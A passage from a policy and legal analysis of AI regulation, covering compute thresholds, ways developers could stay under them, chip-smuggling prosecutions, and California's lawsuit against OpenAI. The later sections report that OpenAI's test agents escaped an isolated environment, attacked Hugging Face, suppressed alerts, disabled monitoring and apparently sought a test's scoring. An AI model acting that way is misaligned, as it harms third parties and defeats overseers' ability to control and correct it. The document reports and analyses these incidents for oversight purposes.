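| US executive order (2023) | 10^26 | The order did not say. A draft rule of 2024 would have counted it | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Counts everything the developer does to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data | In force since August 2025 |
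| California's frontier AI law | 10^26 | Counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes along with the original run | In force since January 2026 |

A developer that spends 9 × 10^25 operations on the first training run and 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning is therefore above California's threshold, although neither stage would cross it alone. If a different company modifies the model, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give that company a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A company could add 9 × 10^24 operations to a model that took 3 × 10^25 without taking on those duties. California's wording is less clear about changes to another company's model. Read literally, it might cover a small firm that lightly fine-tuned a very large model.

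### Six operations per parameter

The usual estimate of training compute multiplies three numbers:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token of text, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. It then does about twice as much work to calculate how the parameter should change, which makes six operations in all. For a model with a trillion parameters:

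- 15 trillion tokens: 6 × 10^12 × 15 × 10^12 = 9 × 10^25
- 17 trillion tokens: 6 × 10^12 × 17 × 10^12 = 1.02 × 10^26

Both models are far above the European threshold, but only the second passes 10^26. Its developer could get below 10^26 by training on 2 percent less text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., DeepMind, 2022) used more than 400 smaller models to fit a formula for how a model's prediction error falls as its size and training data increase. If the formula holds at this scale, this cut would raise the error by less than 0.03 percent, a difference no user would notice and no safety test could detect.

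Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the compute estimate includes only those. Kimi K2, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3 × 10^24 operations. That is a thirtieth of the compute used to train the first model in the example, and below even the European threshold.

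An investigator without access to the model can estimate the compute from the hardware instead. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they average 40 percent of their top speed, the 30,000 rented chips do 1.04 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. At 35 percent they do 9.1 × 10^25. A developer with the same rental bill could therefore be above or below the threshold.

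### Staying below the line

In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), the economists Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen studied how French firms responded to legal size thresholds between 1995 and 2007. Many French labour laws, such as the duty to set up a works council, start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. The economists found a cluster of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop in the number of firms at 50. They estimated that the laws cost firms the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labour would, and cost the economy 3.4 percent of GDP, or 0.9 percent if wages could fall freely.

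Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) later argued, in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, that much of the cluster came from firms misreporting their headcount rather than staying small. The difference matters for AI because an audit can catch a developer that reports a false figure, but not one that actually stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 operations.

No comparable evidence exists about AI developers, and too few of them train models of this size for a cluster to show up in the data. Their incentives also differ, because reporting a training run costs very little compared with the $144 million bill, and the leading developers expect to earn more from a larger model. Avoidance is more likely among companies whose plans already put them near the threshold.

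A larger problem is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. *Beyond Training* and other recent papers draw on a list of such methods by Pistillo and Villalobos. Their *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes how distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, could defeat a threshold. A company could train a large model above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the small model, which falls below the threshold. This works only if the regulator doesn't check for unreleased models.

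Distillation can be very effective. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of which came from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model. The small model then solved 72.6 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. When DeepSeek instead trained the small model with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results, it solved 47 percent.

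Reinforcement learning has also changed how capable a model developers can train with a given amount of compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Europe and California both count reinforcement learning, so a developer can't keep compute out of the total by using it at that stage. But *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* points out that reinforcement learning requires fewer updates between machines than ordinary training. Developers can therefore spread it over several sites, where it is harder to notice.

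The total leaves out the computing done when a model is used, which engineers call inference. A model can produce thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that no existing threshold counts this computing. It suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that uses these methods. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that such methods could make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it. He adds that an older model could not make good use of 100,000 times more computing, though developers were quickly raising that limit.

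Running a model also takes very little computation by comparison. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. If a model with 100 billion parameters writes 10 million tokens on a single problem, it uses 2 × 10^18 operations. That is a fifty-millionth of 10^26, so a regulator looking for large amounts of computation would never see it.

Most developers use these methods to save money or improve their products, not to avoid the law. But as the methods improve, a threshold fixed in a statute will miss a growing number of capable models, even if every developer reports honestly.

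### The case for a first filter

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the researcher Sara Hooker has called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The survey adds that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training, so a dangerous change to a model may barely increase its total compute.

Defenders of thresholds accept most of this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", and a less direct measure of danger than tests of what a model can do. It recommends using compute as an initial filter to decide which models should undergo capability tests. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives compute the same role. On this view, a threshold can catch some harmless models without much of a problem, because their developers only have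 to file a report and run some tests.

The reply is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody will examine them unless the law provides another reason to. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users, so a company that trims its training run to 9.9 × 10^24 can't be sure of avoiding scrutiny. A developer above the threshold can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk. California's definition has neither exception, although a state agency must review it every year from 2027.

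Legislators could also close particular gaps. Ord suggests covering systems above a smaller training threshold if they also use a lot of computing when they run. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Each such addition makes the rule harder to avoid but also harder to apply. With enough exceptions, applying a compute threshold will require the same disputed expert judgement that it was attractive for avoiding.

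### False papers for real servers

American export controls use hardware as a proxy in a different way. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, to limit the computing power Chinese companies can use to develop military and civilian AI. A seller needs a licence and has to know who the final customer is. Smugglers therefore have to lie about the customer, and prosecutors can prove those lies more easily than anything else.

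The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, a Californian manufacturer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their final user. A logistics company repacked many of them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. Servers worth at least $510 million were shipped to China this way during a few weeks in April and May 2025.

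The accused allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working dummy servers to satisfy the manufacturer's compliance staff. Before a Commerce Department inspection, one of the accused, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, and another broker, whom the indictment does not charge, allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial number stickers onto the dummies. A surveillance camera recorded them. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the country and obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

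A smaller case had already led to what a federal prosecutor called the first conviction for diverting AI technology (KEDT, 2025). Alan Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others falsified shipping papers to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. More than $50 million in funding came from China. Hsu had agreed to buy over 7,000 chips from Lenovo, which told The Wire China that the buyer had falsified its identity and its compliance assurances.

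The shipment was large enough to train a model above the European reporting threshold. Running at 40 percent of an H100's top speed, all 7,000 chips working on one model would have reached that threshold in about 41 days and 10^26 operations in about 413 days. Prosecutors did not have to show that anyone planned such a training run.

Singapore's police have relied even more directly on the lie. Singapore has no duty to enforce American export controls, but fraud is a crime there. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) accuses an executive of Aperia International of conspiring to deceive the supplier Dell. The alleged lie was that Aperia would be the final user of the servers, which then went to Malaysia, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. In July 2026 prosecutors also charged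 four companies.

### Dangerous use or only hardware?

These prosecutions differ from Capone's because investigators suspected chip smuggling and the charges were for chip smuggling, so the public learns what the case was about. The false papers are also strong evidence of smuggling, and hardly anyone would glue real serial numbers onto dummy servers for an innocent reason.

The evidence is much weaker on the core harm. An H100 can train a weapons system or a translation service, and the Justice Department itself described the chips in the Hsu case as having both civilian and military uses. Proving an illegal export does not show what the customer did with the chips, and a court might never find out, because the customer is in China.

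The government's view of the danger has also changed. In January 2026, three months after Hsu's plea, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of the H200 and weaker chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change does not excuse Hsu, who had no licence. The policy's conditions include checks on who can use the chips remotely and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold for use in the United States, and a smuggler evades both. But the change would make it hard to justify a heavier sentence for smuggling an H200 on the ground that any H200 in China is an unacceptable danger. In the Super Micro case, the export offence itself carries up to 20 years in prison, four times the maximum for either of the other conspiracies in the indictment.

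Smuggling is only one way to get computing power. Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department reminded sellers that they need a licence to supply advanced chips outside the United States to companies headquartered in China, even if the buyer's office is in another country. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation which found that some Chinese-owned American companies had leased or resold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. A Chinese developer can also rent time on chips abroad over the internet.

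### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 covers such rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the limits on shipments by using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

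"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 40 percent of top speed, 760 H100s would take about a year to do 10^25 operations and more than ten years to do 10^26. A Chinese company that rented slightly fewer could still fine-tune large models and run them for many users.

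Operators might avoid this threshold in the same way as the one for training. The rule adds together the chips in "linked" data centres, which share work over a network, so an operator might stay under it by keeping its sites separate. Morrison Foerster already advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing for Chinese customers from the rest.

Lawyers call this an end-use control, but it depends on who the customer is and how much computing it gets. A Chinese hospital chain training a model to read X-rays would count towards the limit, while a reckless developer headquartered in London would not. That makes sense if the main harm is China's growing military and economic power, since almost any large AI project might contribute to it. The rule is poorly suited to controlling dangerous models, and the government withdrew its licence requirement for the most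 heavily trained models on the same day.

The rule may also reduce companies' trust in the government. Morrison Foerster calls the government's claims about the legality of earlier data centre arrangements "contestable". Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Companies that thought these arrangements were lawful may feel that the government has changed the rules retroactively.

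### What a compute report can prove

The dummy servers show that an inspector who verifies compute reports only by counting machines can be fooled by stickers. It is safer to switch the machines on and have each chip sign a message with a secret key built into it, which a dummy can't do. The reply time also limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in Beijing.

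Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that developers save copies of a model at intervals, along with a record of the training. An inspector could then check the training itself by repeating a short stretch of it and seeing whether it leads from one saved copy to the next.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories, rental bills and electricity records | The most computing that a site could have done | How much of it was training, and for which model |
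| A signed and timed reply from a chip | That the chip is real and roughly where it should be | Who is using it, and for what |
| Saved copies of a model, with part of the training repeated | That the reported run took place | Whether the developer carried out another run elsewhere |

Compute totals are estimates. The European guidelines accept a figure that the developer believes to be accurate within 30 percent, so a company could honestly report 8 × 10^24 operations for a model that took just over the threshold of 10^25. An unreported run at ten times the threshold is easy to prove once someone finds it, but a run at 1.02 times the threshold could lead to a long argument between experts. A regulator should reserve heavy penalties for hidden runs and false records, and respond to a total close to the threshold by asking for better measurements.

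Hidden training runs are the hardest to rule out, because an inspector can check every chip on a developer's list and still miss those that are not on it. Smuggled chips are deliberately kept off the list. Prosecuting smugglers makes the official inventory more complete, which has some value for safety even when nobody knows what the chips were for. The unreleased teacher model that Pistillo and Villalobos describe raises a similar difficulty within a single company. A reporting duty that begins only when a model goes on sale would not cover it, so the duty should apply when training starts.

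## California: the frontier AI law and the lawsuit against OpenAI

California's frontier AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), uses a compute threshold only to determine which developers it covers. Since January 2026, it has required large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework describing how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. To fine a developer for violating its framework, the state does not have to prove that any model is dangerous. But when California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over AI agents that had broken into another company's computers, it used two much older laws and accused OpenAI directly of endangering the public.

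### What SB 53 makes punishable

State senator Scott Wiener first proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have prohibited some releases, required audits and created a dedicated regulatory board, according to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026). SB 53 mainly requires information about catastrophic risk. The statute, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

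The penalty section (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*) covers four kinds of breach. Fines depend on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue.

| Breach by a large frontier developer | What the attorney general has to prove | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to publish or send a required document, such as the safety framework | The developer owed the document and did not produce one that complied | The developer's website and the state's own files |
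| Failing to report a critical safety incident on time | A reportable incident took place and the deadline passed | Dated logs and messages |
| Making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following its framework | The statement was materially false or misleading | The statement and the developer's internal records |
| Failing to follow its own framework | The developer promised something and did not do it | The framework and the test records |

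A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

The attorney general can prove most of these breaches without asking an expert whether a model is dangerous. Incident reporting is a partial exception. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the final amendments, legislators narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. For example, a developer that loses control of a model has to report this only if someone dies or suffers a bodily injury. If a model deceives the developer to escape control or monitoring, the developer must report it even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. To punish a developer for not reporting an incident, the state therefore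 has to prove an injury or argue about the size of a risk, the difficulties a proxy violation is supposed to avoid. Developers don't have to report most near misses, although others could learn from them before anyone gets hurt.

The same amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and excused misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. The good-faith exemption is sensible, because a developer's honest forecast about its model may turn out to be wrong. The lower fine is harder to defend. If a new model earns $5 million a day, $1 million is about five hours of sales. That may be enough to deter a late report, but it would hardly deter a developer from lying about a failed test to avoid a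 month's delay in releasing a model.

The law also gives the state no routine way to check whether developers keep their promises. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Enforcers who choose targets on suspicion are likely to drift into pretextual enforcement. The final amendments also removed contractors from the law's whistleblower protections, so the state may receive fewer tips. The problem extends beyond California. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outsiders had done little to check whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because no standard external audit exists.

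Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a first step in *Trust but Verify*. They argue that because AI changes so fast, legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 lets developers design their own precautions and requires them to disclose evidence that legislators can use later. Stanford's analysis objects that the law produces only a "disclosure of intentions". The two positions are closer than they sound, since Singer and colleagues also want California to build its capacity to test what developers tell it.

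### Promises that developers write for themselves

Fining developers for breaking promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer's framework says an outside laboratory will run a particular biology test before every release, while another's says only that it will "assess biological risks using appropriate methods". If both rush out a model without an outside test, the state can fine the first developer, even if it used the laboratory for all its earlier models, but can't easily fine the second, even if it has never hired one. A lawyer would probably advise the first developer to copy the second's wording.

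SB 53 limits this a little by listing subjects that a framework has to cover, but the developer chooses the details. Singer and colleagues note that California has yet to decide how detailed frameworks should be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. This uncertainty could make developers act more cautiously, but it is easier for them to word their frameworks carefully.

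A developer can also take back a promise. SB 53 allows it to change its framework if it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 pairs of successive versions of developers' frameworks and found that about 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment.

Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of a revision would learn about each material change. Under a strict standard, which required the account to identify the commitment and the direction of the change, 64 percent of changes failed. Under a looser standard that accepted a vague mention, 30 percent failed. By the strict standard, developers did not announce 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one.

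These figures don't show that SB 53 made promises vaguer, because many of the revisions came before the law took effect. The coding is another limitation, because a language model did the first round and no other person coded the documents independently of Zhu. But developers were evidently loosening their frameworks before California could fine them for breaking one, so the law can't be the only cause of any later loosening.

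Zhu proposes that developers should have to list every change. Anthropic already publishes a marked-up copy when it revises its main framework. Zhu examined one such revision in full and found that the markup showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries would have hidden two of them on the strict standard. A duty to publish a marked-up copy would suit a regulator well because anyone can see whether the copy is missing, and a developer would gain nothing by making vague promises. The duty wouldn't stop a developer from weakening its framework, but customers, journalists and legislators would at least notice.

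Other states have followed California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares SB 53 with laws in New York and Illinois that also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on this approach. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident and would face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Because the deadline is shorter than California's, the state will learn of incidents sooner, though the first reports will probably contain more mistakes. Raising the fine for repeat violations is a good way to punish a proxy violation, because a single late report may be an accident but a series is harder to excuse.

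### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that monitors AI companies' policies, accused OpenAI of violating it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, which the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's most capable model to date for carrying out programming tasks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the Preparedness Framework, the company's safety framework. For models in that category, the framework calls for special safeguards against models deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

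OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". The company said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI explained this reading in the safety report that accompanied the model. It said that indirect tests and its own experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

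The Midas Project answered that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

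To prove this proxy violation, the attorney general would only have to show that OpenAI promised certain safeguards and left them out, not that GPT-5.3-Codex could harm anyone. If the promise had been unconditional, the company's records would have been enough to decide the case. But on OpenAI's reading, the promise depends on the model's long-range autonomy, which nobody can measure reliably, so the court would need the kind of disputed expert judgement that the law appeared to avoid.

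A court might decide the case by interpreting the text instead, but two judicial traditions conflict when a developer is accused of breaking a framework it wrote. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they also hesitate to punish anyone for breaking an unclear rule, which would help it.

OpenAI could have avoided the argument by rewriting the sentence before the release and publishing its reasons. SB 53 can therefore punish a developer for saying one thing and doing another, but it doesn't guarantee an added safeguard. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, made a similar point when he called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Accurate wording still has some value, because if OpenAI had openly dropped the safeguard, its customers and other governments could have asked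 why.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. AI agents running on those models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California counts about 700 agents in an intrusion that lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face thought the agents were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test, and said they had accessed five customer datasets.

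SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. California officials said the break-in didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is unsurprising, since there was no sign that anyone had been physically hurt. Wiener said that Newsom should have signed the original bill. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, also asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

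Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on September 30. His office was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with state law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball notes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that reports of a wider Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers had appeared a day earlier.

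### What California alleges

Bonta sued on November 16. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Neither the title page nor the introduction cites SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices and lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes. One allegation, that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, closely resembles a breach that SB 53 punishes. But the state presents the case as about deception and public danger.

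The older laws have a practical advantage because they let Bonta seek more than fines, the only remedy in SB 53's penalty section. He is asking for court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also wants the company to repay money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations. In addition, he seeks $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

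Those penalties could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 testing failures as 80 violations by each defendant, the maximum would be $400,000. If it counted every user who saw a misleading statement, and found that a million had, the maximum would be $5 billion. The court orders matter more for safety, because they could change how OpenAI tests its models.

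The allegations differ in how directly they concern the core harm.

| Allegation | Core harm or proxy | What would help to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tested models that it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring | Core harm | Test logs, earlier warning signs and expert evidence about reasonable care |
| Its testing endangers anyone who depends on a connected computer | Core harm | Evidence about how likely and how serious future escapes are |
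| It misled customers and the public about its safeguards | Partly proxy | Its public statements, set against what happened |
| It did not comply with its own internal policies | Proxy | The policies and the company's records |
| It obstructed the state's investigation | Proxy | The subpoena and what OpenAI handed over |

The main harm is easier to prove here than in most AI disputes, because there was a known victim and OpenAI acknowledged that its models had carried out the attack. The parties may therefore agree on most of what the models did and the harm it caused, and mainly dispute whether OpenAI was at fault.

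Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. He also objects that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models during experiments. This objection is weaker on its own, because a developer can't learn how well a model can hack if the model refuses to try, so some tests have to run without the usual safeguards. It matters more whether OpenAI strengthened the isolation and monitoring enough to compensate. According to Bonta, the company said that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. That is strong evidence that its monitoring failed, but not that a careful company would have prevented the failure.

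The nuisance claim is more ambitious. A public nuisance interferes with a right that a community shares, as when a factory pollutes a river. The state therefore has to explain why the agents' attacks on one platform and a few other systems affect the public at large. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before. In 2017 an appeals court largely upheld a ruling that made three companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes. Inspectors can find lead paint in a house, but here a court would have to estimate how likely future agents are to escape and what they might do.

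The deception claim is probably the easiest to win. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. If the company said that, a judge can compare the statement with the company's failure to notice an attack for days. A vague statement that OpenAI takes safety seriously would be much harder to disprove, which gives developers another reason to make only vague statements.

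If the state won on deception alone, OpenAI might describe its testing more cautiously without changing the testing itself. Boeing's first settlement similarly dealt mostly with fraud and not with the design of its planes. In any settlement, the state should therefore insist that OpenAI change its test environment and that an outside party verify the changes. The case does little of the damage to legitimacy that Richman and Stuntz associate with pretextual charges, because Bonta has said publicly what he thinks the danger is.

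### The 80 incidents

Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

The gap looks bad, but the count alone proves little because losing control of an agent might mean anything from the agent breaking into another company's systems to it opening a website it was supposed to avoid. The state mentions several serious cases, including an attack on OpenAI's own systems and unauthorised access to foreign government databases that hold health information. It would need to show how many of the other cases were as serious.

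OpenAI also had no general duty to publish every incident. Under SB 53, developers send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public can't obtain them through a records request, according to a CalMatters bill digest. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the office must publish an annual summary without names starting in January 2027. The roughly 50 undisclosed incidents would support a deception claim only if OpenAI had implied that its public list was complete or had made safety promises that those incidents contradicted.

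The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's complaint that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the attorney general's office. A judge can resolve this fairly easily by comparing the subpoenas with OpenAI's responses. If OpenAI did withhold the information, a prompt court order to produce it would be more useful than a fine, because the state needs the details of the incidents to decide what to fix.

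### A problem that every lab has

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions.

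Some evidence suggests that the problem is common. According to Johnson, METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. OpenAI could therefore claim selective prosecution, but the claim would probably fail. American courts almost always reject such claims, and a large attack on another company is a legitimate reason to sue one developer first.

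Following common practice isn't a complete defence to a claim of carelessness either. In a 1932 American case, tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tugs carried radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The same reasoning could apply to monitoring AI agents if better methods were available at a reasonable cost.

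OpenAI's reply is stronger as a criticism of policy. If other developers run similar tests with similar safeguards, an order against OpenAI protects the public from only one of them. It might even help a less careful rival that has avoided an incident by luck. Bonta could address this by asking other developers the same questions about their test environments, whether or not they have had a public incident. The legislature could address it better by passing a rule that covers all developers.

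At least eight states had already sued OpenAI, according to Boone, over claims that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages people to hurt themselves or others. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally in June 2026 for claims including negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. These suits also accuse OpenAI of causing the core harm, but that harm is harder to trace than the harm at Hugging Face, where OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. A state has to show, for example, that a conversation contributed to the death of someone who may have had many other troubles.

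### Suing a company over what it discloses

Much of California's case comes from information that OpenAI chose to disclose. The company announced the attack on July 21 and published a report on August 26 acknowledging that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. In October it reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. According to Boone, Bonta cites both the October report and the later research against the company.

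The number of agents was also public before the lawsuit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) had found that about 700 took part. It concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, which differs slightly from Hugging Face's view that they wanted the answers.

Other developers may conclude that they should publish less and keep METR out, especially when nobody outside the company would notice an incident. OpenAI could not have kept the attack on Hugging Face secret for long, because Hugging Face discovered it first, but it could probably have said nothing about agents disabling its internal monitoring. Disclosing incidents of the second kind is especially useful because it warns other developers about a weakness before it leads to an attack.

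It is too early to say whether the lawsuit will have this effect. OpenAI kept publishing after Bonta announced his investigation in September, so the threat of legal action didn't silence it immediately. But it was already under intense scrutiny and may have had more to gain from appearing open than a developer with no public incident would. The state is also suing partly because it thinks OpenAI disclosed too little. If that claim succeeds, companies will have a reason to tell the public more, or at least to avoid boasting about their safeguards.

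Treating disclosed incidents leniently would lower the penalty needed to keep developers honest, as better audits do. Suppose publishing an incident would cost a developer $10 million in lawsuits and lost business, and hiding it carries a 10 percent chance of discovery. Getting caught would have to cost more than $100 million for honesty to be cheaper. If leniency cut the cost of publishing to $1 million, getting caught would only have to cost just over $10 million. That is about the maximum fine per violation in SB 53 before the legislature cut it to $1 million.

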